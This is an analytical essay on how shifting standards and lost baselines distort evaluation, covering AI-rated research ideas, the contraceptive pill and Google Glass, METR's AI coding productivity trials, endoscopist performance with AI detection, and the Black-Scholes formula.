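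The evidence on standards of quality is thinner. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI. They found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Participants who received feedback on their guesses learned to recognise AI text and relied less on this mistaken assumption. But over this short experiment, the feedback made no significant difference to which text they found more readable.

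### Where a human-written anchor fails

The correction in the two-survey study, like the one for the panel of essay readers, fails if raters become more lenient only towards text that reads like AI.

People's leniency towards AI text is probably partly separate from their general leniency. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 comparisons of human and AI writing from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for quality (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference), while the general readers preferred the AI writing (1.82).

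Experience with AI may be part of the reason. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers who reported more skill with AI were more tolerant of its use in writing. Using AI may make people more tolerant, or tolerant people may use it more. The two studies make selective leniency plausible, but they do not show that readers develop it, because neither followed the same readers over time.

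Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by having a language model summarise the published papers in the same format as the AI ideas. The anchor was therefore a human idea worded partly by a machine. Its score would probably have risen too if raters had come to prefer tidy AI summaries, but not if they had come to prefer the sort of idea that AI produces.

Old AI output is a closer match, and Zhang and colleagues had people rate some of it again to test whether familiarity with the survey raised scores. A separate group of 24 junior researchers rated the same seven ideas in both surveys, six of them AI-generated, and the average score rose by only 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). If that were the right correction for the main study, 0.16 points of the AI system's 0.29-point gain would remain. The groups were different and both estimates are noisy, so this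 isn't evidence that the system improved, but it does show that the conclusion can depend heavily on which anchor the evaluator picks.

Using old AI output as anchors would not have revealed the problem in the programming study. If Wen and colleagues had mixed in stored programs from the untrained model, the raters would presumably have scored them as before, because the raters' standards had not changed. With no drift in the anchor scores, the 14.3-point rise in approval would have looked like real progress. Wen and colleagues found the problem because they had thorough tests for each program and could count how many wrong programs the raters accepted. New research ideas come with no such tests, and finding out whether one was any good can take years.

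## Google Glass and the changing standards of technology assessment

The effects of a new technology can take decades to become clear, and by then society may judge them by different values. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, usually to help policymakers decide whether to promote, regulate, modify or ban it. *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (Swierstra, 2015) describes how assessors gave this work more authority by concentrating on harms that were quantifiable, undisputed and directly caused by the technology. These "hard" impacts include explosions and pollution. "Soft" impacts are changes in how people live, such as Facebook's effect on friendship. People disagree about whether these changes are good, and users help to bring them about, so policymakers tend to leave them to private choice.

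Even hard impacts are difficult to act on in time. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) recounts the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that once they become clear, the technology is hard to change. By then, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to it, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct attempts to control it.

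In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) add that nobody knows early on how a technology will affect the values people will later use to judge it. Once that is clearer, the technology is harder to steer in a better direction.

### The contraceptive pill

"Technomoral change" is Swierstra and colleagues' term for the way technology and morality shape each other. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) uses the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands as an example. Before the pill, the dominant view was that sex belonged in marriage and was for having children, and society allowed women less freedom than men. In the decades afterwards, sex before marriage became acceptable, women's sexual autonomy became a firm principle, and marital rape became a crime.

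The pill let women break the rules without the "punishment" of pregnancy and public shame, which was a harm by the standards of the 1950s but looks like liberation by the standards common today. The critics had predicted this effect correctly, so a better forecast would not have settled whether to welcome the pill.

The pill also changed what doctors had reason to do, even though their values stayed the same. Dutch general practitioners had discouraged contraceptives because they were unreliable, and the doctors did not want to share responsibility for abortions when contraception failed. The pill was reliable, so a doctor who wanted fewer abortions now had a reason to prescribe it.

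In fact it made little difference to the abortion rate, according to van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022). Van de Poel cites Ketting's explanation that as people came to see pregnancy as something to plan, they became less willing to accept accidental pregnancies.

abortions = unintended pregnancies × share that women end

If women had 1,000 unintended pregnancies a year and ended 20% of them, there would be 200 abortions. If the pill cut unintended pregnancies to 500 but women ended 40% of those, there would still be 200 abortions. An assessor who looked only at the number of abortions would conclude that the pill had not worked, although it had prevented half of the unintended pregnancies.

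### What people meant by privacy

The pill's effects on values took decades to appear. Kudina and Verbeek wanted to observe a change in values near its start, so they chose Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, which Google sold to early users from 2013. Bystanders worried that a wearer could record them without their noticing.

Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions about Glass to see how people expressed new meanings of privacy. Someone who had thought of privacy as keeping strangers out of their home and letters might realise, on reading about Glass, that they also objected to a stranger recording them in a café. An assessor who began with a fixed definition of privacy would miss this change.

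They conclude that studying "morality in the making" allows a modest, evidence-based form of anticipation. Assessors can follow how values and a technology affect each other as the technology arrives, instead of guessing what people will value in the distant future.

However, a meaning that people express for the first time isn't necessarily new. When Swierstra asks students to write down the norms they follow in class, they list ones that people often break, such as arriving on time and switching off their phones. Most norms go unnoticed until something disrupts them. The café customer may have acquired a new standard because of Glass, or may always have had it and never needed to state it. Researchers can't easily tell which from online discussions, because nobody had asked the same people about wearable cameras before Glass. The evaluators of training courses had a similar problem when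 trainees came to think differently about the quality they were rating, but those evaluators had a pretest.

Most people who discussed Glass had probably never worn it, so the study is better evidence about how people react to the prospect of a device than about how using one changes them. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015, so no one can check whether the new meanings would have lasted if face-worn cameras had become common.

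### The argument that no standard is neutral

Swierstra warns against both "moral presentism", which simply favours current values over future ones, and "moral futurism", which does the opposite.

1. A technology can change the standards that people use to judge it.
2. Any verdict on the technology needs a standard.
3. The available standards are those that people held before the technology and those they hold after it.
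4. The old standards come from a world without the technology, and the new ones developed under its influence, so neither are neutral.
5. Therefore no verdict on the technology is neutral.

It is uncertain how much the pill changed people's standards. Swierstra warns against overstating its effect, since many Dutch people still live by the morals of the 1950s, and others had rejected those morals long before the pill. Van de Poel says that individual values had already started to shift when the pill arrived around 1963. Existing values also affected who benefited from it. Marie and Zwiers, in *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access*, show that Dutch minors in religiously conservative areas were less likely to benefit when they gained legal access in 1970. Simply comparing places where the pill spread with places where it did not would therefore exaggerate its influence. More generally,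 Hopster and colleagues (2022) say that scholars have not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions.

Public standards can even change without many people changing their minds. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because each believes that the others approve of it. In several countries, for example, surveys find much less support for female genital cutting than its prevalence would suggest. If a technology makes it easier to break such a norm, public morality may change quickly while private opinions stay the same. The argument depends only on technology having some influence on standards, though, and the pill very likely had some.

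A verdict on a technology needs a standard, but people with different standards can still agree on much of an assessment. Someone who thinks the pill corrupted the young and someone who thinks it liberated them can agree on how many women took it (about 40% in the Netherlands by 1976) and how often it failed. They may also agree about some harms, such as dangerous side effects. The argument matters most for soft impacts, but it also applies to some hard ones, because the list of undisputed harms changes too. Swierstra notes that being "unnatural" once counted as a clear harm, while hardly anyone noticed whether a technology was sustainable. Engineers and policymakers now treat sustainability as an important criterion and rarely worry about what is unnatural.

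The third step is the weakest, because societies never have just one standard before a technology and another after it. Swierstra describes morality as a field of competing norms, in which the pill helped marginal views become widely accepted. Some Dutch people already believed in sexual freedom in 1955. Their standard can't be a product of the pill, so judging the pill by it isn't circular. The pill's influence only makes the standard's later popularity poor evidence that it is right.

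A standard can also be sound even though a technology helped to produce it. Offering guests a cigarette used to be good manners. That changed after X-rays and computers helped researchers discover the harm smoking does, and few people would doubt the new standard because those technologies contributed to it.

Van de Poel distinguishes a change in people's views from a change in what is right, and sees no obvious reason to think that the pill changed what is right. If it didn't, people in at least one of the two periods were mistaken about sexual morality, and the pill's part in changing their minds doesn't show which. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that no standard is right just because people hold it now or used to hold it, so assessors have to give reasons for the one they use.

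### Learning or getting used to it

Some of those reasons may come from the technology itself. Van de Poel suggests treating a justified change of values as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable, which new information or experience can cause. This kind of change is learning, whereas in accommodation people stop objecting because the technology has become familiar or unavoidable, without any new reason to accept it.

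One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the reasons for the new standard would persuade someone who still held the old one. A host in 1950 who cared about guests' health would have had good reason to stop offering cigarettes after seeing the evidence on cancer. A café customer who objects to hidden cameras learns nothing relevant from hearing that nobody will mind them in ten years. Promoters of new technologies often make claims like this, which Swierstra calls the "argument of habituation".

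The criterion is too strict in some cases. Van de Poel argues that moral knowledge may require relevant experience, so people who have lived with a technology may know something they can't fully explain to those who haven't. But people who have merely got used to the technology may also claim to have such knowledge.

Many real cases are mixed. Early transplant surgeons needed organs from donors who were, in Swierstra's words, "dead enough, but not yet completely dead". A new definition, brain death, allowed them to take organs from bodies that were still alive under the old definitions. This looks like accommodation, because the definition changed when surgeons needed it to. But ventilators could now keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, which the old definitions were not designed for. The need for organs explains some of the interest in the new definition, but does not show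 that the definition is wrong.

When Snap announced its Spectacles camera glasses, a writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, expected them to cause much less concern than Google Glass had. The writer left open whether this would be for morally relevant reasons or because people were getting used to being monitored. Limits on what wearers could do with the videos would be a morally relevant reason, since they would reduce the risk of people being exposed online. But the writer thought such limits would not change the morality of the invasion of privacy itself. A survey that found fewer objections to Spectacles than to Glass would not show which explanation was right.

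### Would people endorse the change if they knew its cause?

In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) examined a similar problem with people's wants. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences like this adaptive, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. He points out that a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because it could not have them, so its preferences can hardly justify keeping them from it.

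A café customer who can no longer avoid cameras may likewise decide that privacy in cafés never mattered. An assessor who then asks customers about privacy will find little harm, and will find less the more completely they have given up on it.

Adjusting to limits isn't always bad. Elster contrasts the fox with people who see their limits clearly and deliberately change what they want, which he calls character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the difference is covert influence, since people are necessarily unaware of what explains their adaptive preferences. The fox couldn't keep sincerely calling the grapes sour if it knew it did so only because they were out of reach.

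This suggests testing a changed standard by telling people what changed it and asking whether they still endorse the new one. The host who stopped offering cigarettes would readily do so, but the café customer might not after learning that only the number of cameras had changed.

One of several objections to this test comes from an example by Marilyn Friedman, which Colburn discusses. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants even more to be rid of such disobedient desires. If she reflects on her wants, she will side with her upbringing and against the part of her that resists it. Similarly, someone who has grown up surrounded by cameras could endorse their own indifference to them, using values that the cameras helped to form.

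The answer can also depend on when people take the test. Most Dutch churchgoers in 1955 would have rejected the change if told that a pill would make their children accept sex before marriage, but many of those children would have endorsed it in 1985. The test cannot show which generation was right, because each judges the change by the values it already has.

People also need to know what caused the change, and historians are still unsure how much the pill contributed. Even correct information may have little effect, as with the warnings about biased writing assistants.

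A failed test isn't conclusive either, because someone may give up a sound belief if they dislike how they came to hold it. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. The test is most useful as a prompt to look for other reasons. If people disown a new standard on learning its cause, assessors should not rely on its popularity, but even endorsement is only weak evidence that people have learned something.

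### Scenarios and repeated assessment

Swierstra's remedy is to write technomoral scenarios, stories about how a technology might disturb present practices and how people's values might change in response. The writers ask, for example, whether a technology will create new choices and what people will then owe one another. Embryo testing turned some disabilities from a matter of fate into something closer to a choice, so parents who decline the tests may have to justify themselves. A scenario written before the tests arrived could have let people discuss that pressure in advance.

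A scenario gives its readers a second set of values to compare with their own. Swierstra thinks readers can learn from the comparison without a timeless standard, because a conflicting view can be enough to make them question their assumptions. But the second set is imaginary, and its writers may leave out the change that matters most. Readers also still judge the story by their current values. Kudina and Verbeek consider such scenarios too speculative to be reliable.

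Another approach is to introduce a technology gradually and assess it repeatedly. Van de Poel recommends closer monitoring and designs that remain easy to change, so that people can act on what they learn. This partly answers Collingridge, because flexible designs make late corrections easier. Kudina and Verbeek object that treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment gives up on anticipating its effects. They see their own study of Glass as a middle course.

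Repeated assessment also needs an anchor, as the essay panel did. Suppose the share of people who object to camera glasses falls from 60% to 30% over five years. If only 30% now object to the original glasses too, greater tolerance probably explains most of the fall, but assessors would still need to find out why people became more tolerant. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral uncertainty in technomoral change*, argue that new technologies are disruptive partly because they leave people unsure what is right. Some respondents may not have settled on a new standard, so assessors should ask whether people object, what their reasons are and how sure they are.

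## Programmers and endoscopists: losing the no-AI comparison

People who adopt a technology may become unwilling or unable to work without it, and evaluators then lose the baseline they need to measure how much it helps. Programmers in a trial of AI coding tools increasingly refused to work without AI, which left gaps in that baseline. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths in the bowel when working without AI after their clinics introduced an AI system, which suggests that the baseline had weakened.

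### A trial that found a slowdown

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran its first trial of coding tools, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

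Earlier field studies had counted output, such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can increase both without getting more done, if it writes wordier code or if developers split one change into several. In METR's trial, the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not affect what counted as a task. The researchers then estimated:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

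Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many were specific to the setting, in which experts worked on large projects they knew well. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between the measured effect and the effect the developers believed AI had is more relevant today. A survey of these developers would have found a large speedup when AI had slowed them down. The researchers discovered the mistake only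 because the same people also did some tasks without AI.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates for the two trials:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
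| Late 2025, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. But METR's main concern was that the estimates were probably biased, which a larger trial would not have fixed.

By late 2025, many developers were using agents, AI tools that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision. More of them told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, so some never joined the trial. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20, even though the trial paid by the hour and doing such a job without AI would have earned them $1,000 instead of $100.

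Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 60% of the time on 40 of them and nothing on the other 60, so the average saving is

(40 × 60% + 60 × 0%) ÷ 100 = 24%

If the developer withholds half of the 40, the trial contains 80 tasks, of which 20 benefit from AI:

(20 × 60% + 60 × 0%) ÷ 80 = 15%

Random assignment does not correct this because the developer withholds the tasks beforehand, so they are missing from both the AI and no-AI groups. The 15% is a fair estimate for the tasks that remain, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

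The estimate can even fall as AI improves. Suppose a better tool saves 80% on the same 40 tasks, which raises the true average saving to 32%, and the developer now withholds 30 of those tasks. The trial then has 70 tasks, 10 of which benefit, and the measured saving is 11%. Someone comparing the two trials would conclude that the new tool was worse.

Some developers also submitted tasks and then failed to finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. This damages the randomisation. If four tasks would take 2, 2, 2 and 10 hours without AI, the average is 4 hours. If AI cuts the longest to 2 hours and doesn't affect the others, the average with AI is 2 hours, a saving of 50%. But if developers abandon the 10-hour task when they can't use AI, the average without AI is also 2 hours and the measured saving disappears. METR's first analysis adjusted for the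 developers' estimates of how hard each task was. The same adjustment would correct some of this bias, but only to the extent that those estimates were accurate.

### Pay, parallel work and the size of the bias

Lower pay also gave developers a reason to stay away, because METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. A developer willing to work without AI for $150 might refuse at $50 even if the tools had not improved. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay probably contributed. Since expectations and pay both changed between the trials, the refusals alone can't show how much of the problem came from AI.

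Agents also made time hard to measure. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and some struggled to say how long a task had taken. If a task takes two hours with or without AI, but a developer with agents can do two at once, timing each task separately shows no saving even though the developer gets twice as much done.

Becker and colleagues had found that developers were poor judges of how much AI helped them, so the tasks developers withheld from the second trial may not have been ones on which AI would have saved them much time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's data to examine this. AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat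 informative, and withholding the most promising tasks would have lowered the estimate.

TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled those in the data that gained most, which gave a time saving of 20%. The figure is rough because TFD chose values that would make it high and did not calculate the uncertainty. It may still be too low. AI saves 90% of the time on a job that takes 2 hours with it and 20 without, and data from the tasks developers were willing to submit can't show how many such jobs they kept back.

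METR concluded that AI probably did speed these developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. It proposed six ways to continue:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition.
- Giving everyone fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding the ones they like to do with AI. But it would give up the first trial's main advantage, which was that developers did their own real work.
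- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selection of tasks. It would put off even more developers, though, and make a real effect harder to detect.
- Observational data, such as records of how developers use AI, would not require anyone to work without it.
- Questionnaires could ask more carefully about productivity.
- Tests of what AI agents can do on their own would provide indirect evidence.

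The first three keep a no-AI group, which will probably become more expensive. As AI saves more time, the extra effort of working without it grows, so researchers will have to pay people more to do it.

### Estimating the baseline instead of observing it

METR's work since then has mostly relied on estimates of what would have happened without AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff spent gave a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

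METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. People use AI where they expect it to help, and the sessions leave out everything else they do. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding but spends another four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall speedup of 2.5 times. AI also leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample that METR checked, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated no-AI time for one staff member.

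The estimated baseline is uncertain too. METR compared the model's estimates with people's estimates for only 34 sessions. The two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually higher. Nobody had done the work without AI, so the comparison measures only how well the model agreed with people, not whether either was right.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the dashboard might not be very important to the project.

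Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The first figure depends on memory, as a then-test does. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that staff knew about the first trial and corrected their answers, but says they may have corrected too much. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may have been unusually keen on AI.

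Counting output is another alternative. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in 2026 that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher achieved. The difference between the two figures shows how much a productivity estimate based on the amount of code depends on assumptions. The first trial had avoided this kind of measure.

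Human baselines also determine what scores mean on some tests of AI working alone. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. People had completed the tasks in the original set, but the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An error in the estimated human time becomes an error in the time horizon. If METR estimates that a task takes 200 hours but a good engineer could do it in 100, a model that succeeds gets credit for a task twice as long as the real one. METR would also overstate the task's length if it timed engineers who had lost the habit of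 working without AI.

### Comparing a company with its own past

METR's most ambitious measurement since the trials also had no group working without AI. To find out whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, METR staff examined the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews there between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

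METR's published estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

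METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. The second would be an error in the baseline. For example, if the models improved by 10 points a year in the earlier period but the benchmarks recorded only 7, a current rate of 14 points a year would look twice as fast when it is really 1.4 times as fast.

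Comparing a company with its past avoids the need to find researchers who will work without AI, but anything else that changed between the two periods also affects the comparison. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and says that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The earlier period also included some AI use, since it covers the months when METR's first group of developers were using Claude. The ratio therefore compares heavy AI use with light use, and could understate the difference between heavy use and none.

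Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

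Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the estimate relies on tests whose answers a computer can check, and companies now train their models to get such answers right. Models can improve on these tests without improving equally at choosing what to research. This is a good reason not to apply the doubling to all of AI research, and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that progress on those tasks has sped up.

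Anthropic's staff put their own gain much higher, at about 12 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so making them faster does not speed up everything. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each:

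speed of progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed takes four times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, also accounts for the computing power needed to train better models and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and estimates a gain in labour of roughly ten times. The match with the staff's estimate is interesting but not strong confirmation, because Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain and the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed.

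### Endoscopists working without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in a patient's bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. Computer-aided detection is AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates reduce patients' later risk of bowel cancer and of dying from it.

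Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they did without AI in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

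If the AI caused this fall, using it can increase its apparent usefulness. Suppose doctors at a hospital find adenomas in 28% of patients on their own and in 30% with AI, an advantage of 2 points. A year later, their unaided rate has fallen to 22%, but their rate with AI is still 30%. The AI's advantage is now 8 points, although the software is the same and patients examined with it are no better off than before.

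measured advantage = (rate with AI − old unaided rate) + (old unaided rate − current unaided rate)

= (30% − 28%) + (28% − 22%) = 2 + 6 = 8 points

The first part is what the hospital gained by adopting AI, and the second is skill that its doctors lost. If the rate with AI fell to 26%, a trial would still show an advantage of 4 points, even though doctors would now find fewer adenomas with AI than they used to find without it. Withholding the AI from randomly chosen patients would not reveal this decline, because the same doctors, now less skilled, would examine them.

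Both comparisons are useful. A hospital that wants to know whether adopting AI was worthwhile should compare its current results with those from before adoption. To find out what would happen if the software failed tomorrow, it should compare them with the current unaided rate, and 8 points would be the correct difference.

A fall of 6 points is large compared with some estimates of what AI adds. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an observational study of 17,604 colonoscopies, found a detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, a difference of about 2 points. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, found a much larger difference, 59.1% against 46.6%. If the same doctors work both with and without AI during such a study, their unaided results could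 suffer in the way the Polish study suggests, though neither result shows that the unaided doctors had lost skill.

### Did the doctors really lose skill?

The Polish study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something other than AI use may have changed between them. Detection rates can vary with the season or drift over time. Doctors with a heavier workload may look less carefully. The patients may also have been different, which can strongly affect detection rates.

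Data from Norway show how much the mix of patients can affect detection rates. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 in every 100 patients came from the second group instead of the first, the overall rate would fall by 6 percentage points with no change in anyone's skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower after the AI arrived. However, they could only adjust for differences they had recorded.

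Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

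This is evidence against lasting damage, but it does not directly contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors used AI for some patients and not for others during the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors no longer have AI. Even a temporary loss would distort an evaluation that compares aided and unaided work while the AI is in use, as most such evaluations do.

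AI did not raise the detection rate of the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill, since the last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other studies do not show a general decline either. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, though that study too could have missed a loss of skill offset by learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

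It is plausible that some experienced doctors become less attentive when working without AI during periods when they use it regularly, but the evidence for this is one observational study. A lasting loss of skill looks less likely, at least after exposure as limited as it was in Norway.

### Errors in opposite directions

In the programming trial, the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing, so AI's benefit looked too small. A loss of skill among doctors would make that benefit look too large. Both biases can occur in the same study. A developer who has spent a year directing agents may be slower at writing code by hand, or may put less effort into tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

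In the invented example of the 100 tasks, AI saved 24% of the time, but the trial measured 15% because the developer withheld some tasks. On the remaining tasks, the developer's average time with AI is 85% of the time they used to need without it. If unaided work now takes 10% longer than it used to, and work with AI takes the same time as before, the trial would compare 85 with 110 and measure a saving of 23%. This is close to the true figure only because the slowdown in unaided work happens to offset most of the error from the withheld tasks.

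This weakens METR's conclusion that the second trial probably gave a lower bound on AI's benefit. The conclusion is sound if the main problem was people and tasks missing from the trial, as the developers' own accounts suggest. But it also assumes that the developers who stayed worked as well without AI as they used to.

The Polish researchers could at least see that unaided performance had changed, because they had records from before the AI arrived. METR also knows how long the ten developers who took part in both trials took without AI in early 2025. But they did different tasks in the second trial. To compare the two, METR would have to rely on the developers' forecasts of how long each task should take without AI, and months of working with agents may have changed those forecasts too.

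## An option-pricing formula and hospital alerts: outcomes changed by the prediction

Evaluators usually judge a predictive model by comparing its predictions with what happened. This can mislead them when people act on the predictions and change the outcome. Traders seem to have made an option-pricing formula more accurate by using it, while a hospital alert can look less accurate because staff respond to it.

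### What the formula predicts

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike price, on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell one.

In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes the reasoning behind it. An investor who owns a call option can cancel the risk of small moves in the share price by selling the right number of borrowed shares and adjusting that number as the price changes. A position with no risk should earn the same interest as a safe loan, since otherwise traders could profit without taking any risk. The formula gives the only option price that meets this condition.

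That price depends on the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. If a share trades at $100 and interest is zero, a three-month option to buy it at $100 should cost about $4 at a volatility of 20% a year and about $8 at 40%. Traders can also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that gives the option's market price, called its implied volatility. If this option sells for $8, its implied volatility is about 40%.

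A share has only one volatility, so all options on it that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. Checking this became the main test of the formula.

### From a rough fit to a close one

Black and Scholes tested the formula on a New York broker's records and found only an approximate fit. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices there were even further from the formula. By the late 1970s the differences were too small to matter economically.

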